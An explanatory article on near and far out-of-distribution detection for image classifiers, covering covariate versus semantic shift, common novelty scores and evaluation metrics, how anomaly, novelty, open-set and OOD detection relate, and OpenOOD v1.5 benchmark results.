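# Near and far distribution shift in novelty detection, and the difference between new classes and changed conditions

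## What counts as a novel input, and what makes it near or far?

Novelty detection is the task of noticing when a trained machine-learning model receives an input unlike its training data. It is also studied under other names, including out-of-distribution detection. The task matters most for classifiers, because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its learned labels to every input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the subject, gives the examples of a food classifier to which users upload selfies and a self-driving car that should hand control back to the driver when it meets an object absent from its training data.

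Consider an image classifier that has learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. After training on 50,000 of these photographs, a network of modest size labels about 95% of the test photographs correctly, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. Now three more images reach the classifier:

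- a wolf, from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred other classes;
- a house number, from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a dataset of digits cropped from street photographs;
- a dog, so from a known class, but badly blurred.

The classifier will assign one of its labels to each of the wolf, the house number and the blurred dog. None of its labels is correct for the wolf or the house number, but one is correct for the blurred dog, and a good classifier should still choose it.

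An input can count as in-distribution (ID) either because it comes from the training distribution or because it belongs to one of the training classes. The blurred dog meets only the second criterion. Most of the literature goes by class, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that belongs to none of the training classes. The blurred dog is then a covariate-shifted ID input, meaning that its class is familiar but its condition is not. Zhang and colleagues take this view for image classification and use a blurry dog as their example.

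They also offer a more general definition, having found none in earlier work. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any share below 100%, some region of input-label pairs holds more than that share of the new distribution's probability and almost none of the training distribution's. A photograph of a car paired with the label "car" has zero probability in a dataset of animals, so cars are OOD for an animal classifier. Read literally, this definition would also include the blurred dogs if the training photographs contained nothing comparably blurred, because the pair (blurred image, "dog") then has no probability in training either. It can therefore disagree with the definition by class about the blurred dogs, although the two agree about the wolf.

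### Two kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look or read that leaves their true class unchanged. In symbols, the distribution of inputs changes and the rule linking inputs to labels does not:

$$P_{\text{test}}(x) \neq P_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x).$$

The blurred dog is one case, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives another, a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The second condition concerns the true label, not the classifier's prediction, which may be wrong. Both conditions are necessary because new classes bring new images and so change $P(x)$ too.

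Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows, so that its true class is not among the training classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write this as two sets of labels with no member in common:

$$Y_{\text{train}} \cap Y_{\text{test}} = \emptyset, \quad \text{so that } P_{\text{train}}(y) = 0 \text{ for every } y \in Y_{\text{test}}.$$

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, $P_{\text{train}}(\text{wolf}) = 0$. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) had used the same condition three years earlier and called the other kind of shift "non-semantic shift". Strictly, the condition describes a test set containing only new classes. In a working system, wolves and dogs arrive mixed together, so the condition holds only for the wolves.

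Other published formulas for semantic shift say something different, and the difference is more than notation. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, write $P_{\text{test}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y)$, as the survey by Yang and colleagues also does. Wolves satisfy this. So does a test set with the same ten classes in which half the pictures are dogs instead of a tenth, and nothing in that set is new. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, require instead that

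$$P_{\text{test}}(C \mid X) \neq P_{\text{train}}(C \mid X), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(X) = P_{\text{train}}(X),$$

where $C$ is the class. Wolves fail this test, because adding pictures of wolves changes $P(X)$. What does pass is a set of exactly the same photographs on which somebody has swapped the labels "cat" and "dog". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* has separate names for these situations: label shift, where the class frequencies change and each class looks the same as before, and concept shift, where the inputs stay the same and their labelling changes. Neither one requires a new class.

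The disagreement matters little in practice, because the text around both formulas makes clear that they are meant for unseen classes, and the experiments test on unseen classes. But the disjoint-labels version is the only one of the three that includes the wolf and excludes the other two cases.

The house number involves both shifts. Its true label is not among the ten classes, and it differs from CIFAR-10 photographs in framing, colour and texture. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, objected to test sets of this sort because low-level image statistics are enough to tell house numbers, scenes or random noise from CIFAR-10. A detector could flag the house number from those statistics alone, without using any information about what the image depicts.

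Whether a shift is semantic also depends on the model's task. In Ahmed and Courville's example, a kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes, but not for one that recognises objects. They conclude that detection is well motivated only for semantic shift, relative to a stated task, and that models should be robust to camera and compression artefacts. In their survey, Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical images or an agent meant to play only one game, where it can be right to reject any input that departs from the training data. Even when the task is fixed, people disagree about where one class ends and the next begins.

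### How a detector scores an input

A detector is a rule that gives each input a novelty score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) \geq \lambda, \text{ and accept it as ID otherwise.}$$

Zhang and colleagues define the score so that a high value means novel. Many papers use a high value to mean familiar instead. The choice makes no substantive difference, but it's easy to mix up the two conventions when comparing papers.

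Most scores reuse quantities that the classifier already computes. The network first turns an image into a list of features $h$, the activations of its next-to-last layer. A final linear layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits $g_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities $p_k = e^{g_k} / \sum_j e^{g_j}$, which sum to one across the ten classes.

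That final step is why a classifier's confidence can mislead. The probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so they are in effect conditional on the input being ID. Hsu and colleagues spell this out with a binary variable $d_{in}$, which means "this input is in-distribution":

$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the wolf has a 0.1 probability of being ID and a 0.09 joint probability of being ID and a dog. Both numbers are suitably low, but an ordinary classifier estimates their quotient, 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, so it assigns 90% confidence to "dog".

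With every score turned so that higher means more novel, five basic ones are:

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $1 - \max_k p_k$ | How far the classifier's top probability falls short of certainty. |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_k g_k$ | How weak the strongest raw class score is, before the softmax rescales it. |
| Energy | $-T \log \sum_k e^{g_k/T}$ | How weak the class scores are taken together, with the largest counting most; $T$ is a temperature, often 1. |
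| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_k\, (h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k)$ | How far the features lie from the nearest class mean $\mu_k$, relative to the spread $\Sigma$ of the training features around their class means. |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert h - h_{(i)} \rVert$ | How far the features lie, on average, from those of the $m$ most similar training images. |

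The first four follow the formulas collected in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), with signs changed where necessary. Gabetni and colleagues use the fifth in this averaged form. MSP, maximum logit and energy are logit-based detectors, and the two distances are feature-based. None requires retraining the classifier, though the distances need statistics or stored features from the training set.

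Maximum logit can separate two inputs that MSP scores the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits and not on their overall level. If a three-class classifier gives one input logits of (5, 0, 0) and another (9, 4, 4), both get a top probability of 0.987 and the same MSP score. Their maximum-logit scores are −5 and −9, and their energies, with $T = 1$, are about −5.01 and −9.01, so the first input is more novel by both of these scores.

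The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the Mahalanobis distance has a similar effect on directions in feature space. If the features vary independently, a step of two units from the mean in a direction where training features have a standard deviation of 1 adds $2^2 = 4$ to the score. The same step in a direction where the standard deviation is 4 adds only $(2/4)^2 = 0.25$, since the features of known images often vary that much.

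### How to tell whether a detector works

The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

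With few enough inputs it can be worked out by hand. Suppose a detector gives these invented scores:

| Familiar input | Score | Novel input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.1 | wolf | 0.3 |
| ship | 0.2 | leopard | 0.5 |
| blurred dog | 0.6 | house number | 0.9 |

There are nine ways to pair a novel input with a familiar one. The wolf outscores the cat and the ship but not the blurred dog, which makes two correct pairs. The leopard also gets two, and the house number gets all three. Seven pairs out of nine are in the right order, so the AUROC is 77.8%. (A tie would count as half.)

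If the test leaves out the blurred dog, the same detector has an AUROC of 100%, because all six remaining pairs are in the right order. If the blurred dog instead counts as novel, on the view that any change of distribution should raise an alarm, all eight pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is again 100%. Only the rule about the blurred dog has changed. Full-spectrum detection keeps such inputs in the test and counts them as familiar, while the more usual test leaves them out.

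FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which inputs a paper treats as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it flags 95% of novel inputs. The survey by Yang and colleagues treats familiar inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

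The six scores above include only three inputs of each kind, so reaching 95% means getting all three right. To flag every novel input, the threshold must come down to 0.3, and one of the three familiar inputs, the blurred dog, is wrongly flagged. To accept every familiar input, the threshold must go above 0.6, and two of the three novel inputs, the wolf and the leopard, are wrongly accepted. The FPR@95 is therefore 33% if novel inputs are the positive class and 67% if familiar inputs are. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the score's direction is reversed along with the labels. Some papers report TNR@TPR95 instead, which is 100% minus the FPR@95.

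Neither measure accounts for how rare novel inputs are, so Ahmed and Courville preferred one based on precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. Suppose a detector flags 95% of novel inputs and 10% of familiar ones. If it receives 10,000 familiar inputs and 20 novel ones, it raises 1,000 false alarms and 19 genuine ones, a precision of less than 2%. With equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs, its precision would be about 90%.

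### Three ways to draw the line between near and far

Near-OOD inputs are novel inputs that closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs are those that clearly differ from it. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the wolf is near and the house number is far. Researchers have used three different criteria for resemblance, often without noting that they differ.

The oldest intuition is that meaning determines whether an input is near or far. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes near-OOD classes as closely related to the known ones, with "dog" and "wolf" as its example, and far-OOD classes as distant in label space and semantic space. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detection (finding and naming the objects in a picture), uses a list of categories close to those of Pascal VOC, a standard dataset of everyday objects. Images that contained a listed category went into the near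 set and the rest into the far set, and people then checked both sets by hand. This rule is easy to explain, but someone has to decide which categories belong on the list.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues also say that they grouped datasets by content and semantics. Their near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, both sets of small object photographs, and their far group is handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. But these labels apply to whole datasets, and CIFAR-100 contains apples and bottles as well as wolves. It is hard to say which of the ten known classes an apple resembles in meaning. The apple images do come from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10 and, like its images, are small photographs of a single object, so the group is near partly because of how its images look.

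The second criterion is visual or statistical similarity, which has the advantage that it can be computed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how far each test dataset lies from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space. They used four distances, two that compare the datasets as a whole and two that compare each image with the known classes, using either the average image of a class or its name. A clustering algorithm then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it labelled the house numbers dataset mid, although the OpenOOD benchmark lists it as far. The algorithm compares the candidate datasets with one another, so a dataset's label can depend on which others are included. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add that CLIP may be less faithful for fine-grained classes, and that its distances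 need not match the points at which a given classifier fails.

Other groups have measured shift for single images. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to its closest training image, using a network trained without labels on a different photograph collection. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the two kinds of shift separately. They compare the question of how different an input must be to count as OOD with the Sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap, and they propose measuring the degree of shift instead of arguing over the cut-off. Their method uses captions that vary either the subject or the style to learn how to split a CLIP feature vector into a subject half and a style half. An image's semantic distance is its distance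 to the nearest training image in the subject half, and its covariate distance is the same measure in the style half. With ImageNet-1K (a thousand classes) as the training data, they divided images from the much larger ImageNet-21K into eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift.

The third criterion is how hard detectors find the dataset. Zhang and colleagues adopted it for ImageNet because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for similarity of meaning to give a clear line between near and far. They grouped candidate datasets by how well existing detectors did on each. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group contains iNaturalist (photographs of living species), Textures and OpenImage-O. By meaning alone, iNaturalist could arguably belong in the near group, since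 many of ImageNet's own classes are living things. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes the same ImageNet groups as "defined empirically based on detection difficulty".

The most familiar finding in the field, that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far-OOD ones, is therefore partly true by definition on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues use "hard-OOD" and "easy-OOD" as synonyms for near and far, and they cite the large AUROC gap between the groups as a sign that the groups really differ in difficulty. But they had sorted the datasets by how difficult they were for a set of detectors, so those detectors had to show a gap.

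Sorting datasets by difficulty only partly explains why detectors do worse on near inputs than on far ones. It guarantees neither the size of the gap nor that a detector that works in a new way will show it. Measuring nearness without reference to detectors' results also gives the same general picture. When Long and colleagues tested detectors on their graded images, the AUROC of most of them rose by close to 40 points from the smallest semantic distance to the largest. Two of the methods hardly responded to semantic distance, which a split by difficulty would have tended to hide. The CIFAR groups were chosen by content, so the near group can turn out to be easier to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the plain MSP score separates the near group slightly better than the far one.

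## How do anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection relate?

Several research fields deal with unfamiliar inputs, and they developed largely separately. The oldest is anomaly detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace it to a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to "deviate markedly" from the others in its set. They object that this definition doesn't specify how to measure the deviation or how large it must be.

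Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues named a second field in their 2013 paper *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They objected that almost all computer vision experiments tested a system only on classes it had trained on, and defined a task in which unknown classes also appear during testing. Some existing systems already declined to answer when they were uncertain. *Learning and the Unknown*, a later survey, explains that this is not enough because a classifier can be confident about an unknown input. For example, a classifier that is 90% confident that a wolf is a dog would not decline to answer.

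"Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" is the newest of the four terms. In their survey, Yang and colleagues date it to 2017 and connect it with the observation that deep networks are often overconfident about images and texts from outside their training classes. They also propose a framework, generalized OOD detection, that covers anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection. All five tasks aim to find what falls outside the data treated as in-distribution.

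### Four criteria and five tasks

Four either-or questions separate the tasks:

- Is the aim to find covariate shift or semantic shift?
- Do the known data form one class or several?
- Must the system also sort the known inputs into their classes?
- Does the detector learn from a training set and then judge new inputs, or does it have the whole collection, odd items included, from the start? Yang and colleagues call the first arrangement inductive and the second transductive.

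| Task | Shift sought | Known classes | Classifies known inputs? | All data available at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | One, or several treated as one | No | No |
| Semantic anomaly detection, or one-class novelty detection | Semantic | One | No | No |
| Multi-class novelty detection | Semantic | Several | No | No |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | No |
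| OOD detection | Semantic, in most work | Usually several | Yes, in most work | No |
| Outlier detection | Either | Whatever forms the majority | No | Yes |

Animal photographs can illustrate all of these tasks. In sensory anomaly detection, a model trained on sharp photographs of dogs has to detect blurred ones, and the test contains no other animals. One application is industrial inspection, where every item on the line is the same product and the anomaly is a scratch or a dent.

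If only the kind of shift changes, the blurred dog becomes normal and a wolf becomes the anomaly. This is semantic anomaly detection, which Yang and colleagues treat as the same task as one-class novelty detection. They see the difference as one of attitude, because people who look for anomalies usually suspect error, fraud or malice, while people who look for novelties want to keep them, perhaps to teach the model a new class.

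Suppose the training set now also includes cats and horses. A cat, which the previous detector should have flagged, is now familiar, but the wolf is still novel. In multi-class novelty detection, the system only has to label each input "known" or "novel", so it doesn't need to tell a cat from a horse. Open-set recognition and OOD detection also require the system to classify the known inputs, so it must label the cat "cat" and reject the wolf.

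The last criterion is whether there is a separate training set, which outlier detection lacks. Given a single folder of 1,000 photographs, 970 of them of dogs, the task is to find the ones that don't belong. The majority defines what is normal, so in a folder of 970 wolves and 30 dogs, the dogs would be the outliers. Outlier detection also loosens the first criterion, because a badly blurred photograph of a dog may count as an outlier too. It is useful for cleaning a dataset before training on it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it fits their framework least well.

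Some of the boundaries are less firm than they appear in the table. Yang and colleagues first define semantic anomaly detection as having one normal class, but later split it into one-class and multi-class versions. They also exempt density-based OOD methods from the classification requirement, since modeling the density of the training data does not require a classifier.

### Open-set recognition and OOD detection in the framework

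The table's rows for open-set recognition and OOD detection are almost identical. Yang and colleagues say that the two solve the same problem, and they list three differences. The most visible is how researchers build a test. An open-set test usually splits one dataset by class. With MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a model might train on the first six classes and be tested with the other four as unknowns. An OOD test treats one whole dataset, such as CIFAR-10, as known and others, such as images of house numbers, as unknown.

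This difference affects how hard the tests are. The unknown classes in an open-set test come from the same collection as the known ones, so they tend to share its framing, resolution and style. House numbers, by contrast, differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in framing and style. Open-set tests therefore tend to resemble near-OOD tests, and the near group in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark includes SSB-hard, a dataset from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which came out of open-set research.

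The other two differences concern methods and scope. Open-set researchers discourage extra training data, such as the real outliers often used in OOD detection, because open-set methods are expected to guarantee a bound on the risk of accepting inputs far from the known classes. One exception is OpenGAN, an open-set method that uses real unknown images to choose between candidate models. OOD detection also has a broader scope, including tasks such as multi-label classification, where one image can have several correct labels.

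### The case of a single known class

Salehi and colleagues arrange the fields differently. In open-set recognition, a model trained on $K$ of a dataset's $N$ classes must label inputs from those $K$ classes correctly and detect inputs from the other $N-K$. Novelty detection is the extreme case in which $K = 1$. If the classes are dogs, cats, horses and wolves, a model trained on the first three does open-set recognition, and a model trained on dogs alone does novelty detection. With one training class there is nothing to classify, so the definition needs no separate criterion to drop the classification requirement. However, multi-class novelty detection, which Yang and colleagues list as a task of its own, has no obvious place in this arrangement.

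The two arrangements agree about what the one-class detector should flag, but treating it as a small open-set problem hides the fact that most scores from the classification literature stop working. With a single class, the softmax probability is $e^{g_1}/e^{g_1} = 1$ for every input, so the MSP novelty score is 0 for a dog, a wolf and a house number alike. Salehi and colleagues describe the same problem in training, where a model can satisfy its objective by mapping every input to the one label. They cite Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place normal inputs close to one point in feature space. After enough training, the network places every input at that point, including abnormal ones.

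One remedy is to invent a classification task. The method applies several transformations $T_1, T_2, \dots$ to each training image, such as rotations, and trains a network to recognise which one it applied. For a new image $x$, the familiarity score is

$$\sum_i P(T_i \mid T_i(x)),$$

the sum of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct answers. If the network has learned only from dogs, it should recognise a rotated dog more reliably than a rotated truck.

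Salehi and colleagues also draw the line between anomaly and novelty detection differently, by whether the training data are clean. In novelty detection all the training examples are normal, while in anomaly detection some unlabelled abnormal ones may be mixed in. Adding a few unlabelled wolves to a training set of dogs would therefore turn novelty detection into anomaly detection, even though the kind of shift has not changed.

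### Where the names still conflict

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) illustrates a third usage with cats. If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a new breed of cat is a novelty. In the framework of Yang and colleagues, the dog would be the novelty because it belongs to a new class. The new breed would probably be normal, since they want a hot dog detector to ignore the difference between French and American hot dogs. They also use "outlier" for the minority in a mixed collection, whereas the outlier in the cat example is a legitimate but improbable member of the normal class. According to the review, the methods for finding anomalies, outliers and novelties are essentially the same.

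*Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023), which compares earlier surveys, reports a similar three-way split but finds no full agreement on it. It also lists older synonyms, including "rogue values", "mavericks" and "dirty data".

Authors also use the terms for kinds of shift differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" and "semantic shift" interchangeably for the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Others reserve "concept shift" for familiar inputs whose labelling has changed. The paper also calls a dog in a raincoat against a dark background out-of-distribution because its appearance has shifted, but under the class-based definition it is an in-distribution input with covariate shift.

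*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025), which proposes testing detectors by cross-validation, nevertheless adopts the five-task scheme. It classes both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs as semantic anomalies and separates them by how similar they are to the known classes. Under this definition, a blurred image of a dog is neither near-OOD nor far-OOD if dogs are a known class.

### What vision-language models changed

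CLIP and similar models can score how well an image matches a piece of text, so they can classify images from a list of class names without further training. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) revised the framework after counting the papers in leading venues that applied such models to each task. Up to June 2024, they list 13 papers on OOD detection, six on sensory anomaly detection, two on semantic anomaly or novelty detection, one on outlier detection and none on open-set recognition. They conclude that only OOD detection and sensory anomaly detection remain active challenges.

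Their explanations differ by task. One-class novelty detection already had results of around 99% on its usual image datasets, which left little room to improve. Multi-class novelty detection treats the known classes as a single group, so it doesn't use CLIP's ability to tell them apart. They think open-set recognition has become part of "hard" OOD detection, because OOD researchers began to split ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown groups. One such split, ImageNet-protocol, started as an open-set benchmark.

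The meaning of "in-distribution" changed as well. CLIP was trained on a vast collection of images and captions that almost certainly includes wolves, so a wolf can no longer count as novel because it is absent from the training data. Miyai and colleagues instead define the ID classes as the ones the user names. A wolf is OOD if the list is "dog, cat, horse" and becomes ID if the user adds "wolf", even though the model hasn't changed. Sensory anomaly detection needed no new definition, because a faulty circuit board is faulty whatever the model has learned.

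How far open-set recognition has merged into OOD detection varies across the literature. The count by Miyai and colleagues covers only work with vision-language models, and the term "open-set recognition" is still in use elsewhere. *COSTARR* (2025) and *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) both use the open-set label, but they also cite methods from OOD detection. The first cites the energy score, and the second cites ReAct, which cuts off unusually high activations before scoring.

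### Do the methods behave differently?

If open-set recognition and OOD detection are one problem, a method that does well on one field's tests should do well on the other's. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) is based on the similar premise that methods from one field often apply to the others, and it puts over 30 of them into one codebase. Wang and colleagues tested the idea by running methods from both fields on both fields' tests.

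For the OOD test they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it against six other datasets, among them house numbers, textures and scenes. For the open-set test they trained a new network for each of four splits. One split trains on six CIFAR-10 classes and treats the other four as unknown. Two more train on four CIFAR-10 classes and take 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, and the last divides up Tiny ImageNet. They repeated everything five times and averaged the results. A selection of the AUROCs for ordinarily trained networks:

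| Score | Field it came from | OOD tests (%) | Open-set tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized ODIN | OOD detection | 97.2 | 86.2 |
| Energy | OOD detection | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Maximum logit | Open-set recognition | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| MSP | OOD detection | 93.4 | 88.9 |
| Maximum logit with SHE | Both | 81.8 | 77.6 |
| SEM | OOD detection | 73.7 | 42.3 (three splits only) |

SHE compares an input's features with those of each known class, and SEM comes from research on full-spectrum detection.

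Wang and colleagues describe the correlation between the two kinds of test as strong. Across all 11 scores they ran on ordinarily trained networks, the averages give a correlation coefficient of about 0.91, but much of that comes from the weakest scores. Without SEM the coefficient is 0.83, and without SEM and SHE it is about 0.52. The same scores do poorly on both kinds of test, but the order of the rest matches only moderately. The clearest mismatch is Generalized ODIN, which ranks first of the 11 on the OOD tests and sixth on the open-set tests.

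The results still give little reason to keep the two sets of methods separate. Energy and maximum logit, which come from different fields, score within 0.2 points of each other on both tests. ARPL+CS, a training method from open-set research, learns points in feature space that lie far from every known class. With the maximum-logit score, it raised the OOD average from 94.4% to 95.1% and the open-set average from 90.3% to 92.3%. Training on real outliers also raised both averages.

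### Two views of what OOD detection is for

After finding that the methods transfer, Wang and colleagues propose that open-set recognition deals with semantic shift, while OOD detection deals with covariate shift. They call attributes semantic if they determine an image's class, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and covariate if they can vary freely within a class.

In one experiment, they trained a network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation at the output of each of its four blocks. Images from the unseen CIFAR-10 classes produced almost the same activations as familiar images in the early blocks and differed only in later ones. Some of the OOD datasets, such as house numbers, already differed in the early blocks, which respond mostly to edges and texture. This suggests that the usual OOD tests contain a large change in appearance that open-set tests mostly lack.

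But the six OOD datasets also share no classes with CIFAR-10, so a detector could succeed on them by detecting either new classes or changed conditions. Yang and colleagues put both fields under semantic shift because their definition concerns what a system should reject, which in most applications is an input with no correct label. They acknowledge that some OOD researchers also try to detect covariate shift, and call the practice controversial because it conflicts with the effort to make models cope with changed conditions. Their framework describes the stated aim of most OOD work, but Wang and colleagues are right that the tests do not isolate that aim. Wang and colleagues' proposal is better read as a suggestion for what the field could study than as an account of what it has measured so far. They also say that no single framing is best.

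To study covariate shift alone, they had to add other test sets, including ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The energy score reached an AUROC of 87% on ImageNet-R. Under their proposal this is a good result, because the detector detected the change of style. Full-spectrum detection counts the renditions as familiar, so the same 87% means the detector tends to score a drawing of a known animal as more novel than a photograph of one.

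## How much worse do detectors do on near inputs than on far ones?

The size of the gap depends on which images count as near, which network the detector uses, and how much of the test the detector's designers could see in advance. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, holds these constant, so its figures come first.

### How OpenOOD v1.5 sets up the test

The benchmark has four versions, each with its own known classes. One of them, ImageNet-200, is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, made so that experiments take less compute. For the three smaller versions, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they mostly used an already trained ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family.

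| Known classes | Network and its accuracy | Near test sets | Far test sets | Outliers for training | Outliers for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 95.1% | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, 77.3% | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Same as CIFAR-10 | Same as CIFAR-10 | Same as CIFAR-10 |
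| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18, 86.4% | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes | Part of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, 76.2% | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None | Part of OpenImage-O |

The last two columns are included because some detectors train on real outliers and many have settings that need tuning. The benchmark requires that the outliers for training, tuning and testing share no classes. Otherwise a detector could learn the "novel" classes before the test, and the task would become ordinary supervised classification. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers overlapped with the test outliers, and several earlier papers had tuned their settings on the test images.

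To meet the requirement for the CIFAR versions, Zhang and colleagues started from the 800 ImageNet classes that Tiny ImageNet does not use and dropped 203 that were related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597. They also deleted 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene photographs from the CIFAR-10 test because their content overlapped with the known classes. They supply no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to collect images that did not overlap with the test sets.

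The rule covers classes but not the general kind of image. On ImageNet, the tuning outliers come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far test sets, so detectors are tuned to do well on far-like images. This may widen the gap somewhat for detectors with settings to tune. On CIFAR, the tuning outliers come from Tiny ImageNet, a near set.

### The size of the gap

These are the AUROCs, in percent, for four detectors on all four versions, with the near score first and the far score second:

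| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

ASH prunes a large share of the activations in the network's next-to-last layer before the network computes the logits. On ImageNet-1K it has the best near and far scores of the four, but its near score is more than 17 points below its far score.

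100 minus the AUROC is the percentage of pairs, each made up of one known and one novel input, that a detector puts in the wrong order. On ImageNet-1K, MSP misorders about 24% of near pairs and 15% of far pairs, while ASH misorders 22% and 4%. Replacing MSP with ASH therefore removes 71% of the far errors but only 9% of the near ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that near scores rose with far scores across methods on ImageNet-1K, but more slowly. They suggest this is because near inputs are harder and because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far datasets. The best near score they found was 82.16%, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, a technique that mixes altered copies of each training image. The same combination scored 96.05% on far inputs.

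The CIFAR-10 groups, which were not sorted by difficulty as the ImageNet ones were, give a smaller gap of 2.7 points for MSP.

Near inputs are hard to detect because their energy scores are close to those of known images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports these scores for the ImageNet ResNet-50, where a higher score means a more familiar image. The known images average 17.2, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The near sets SSB-hard and NINCO average 14.0 and 13.1, both within one standard deviation of the known average, while the three far sets average between 11.4 and 11.6. A threshold low enough to accept most known images will therefore also accept many near images.

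### The exception on CIFAR-100

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, MSP scores 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far group. The difference is several times larger than the variation between the three training runs, so it is probably not due to chance. Energy also does worse on the far group, while the nearest-neighbour distance does better there.

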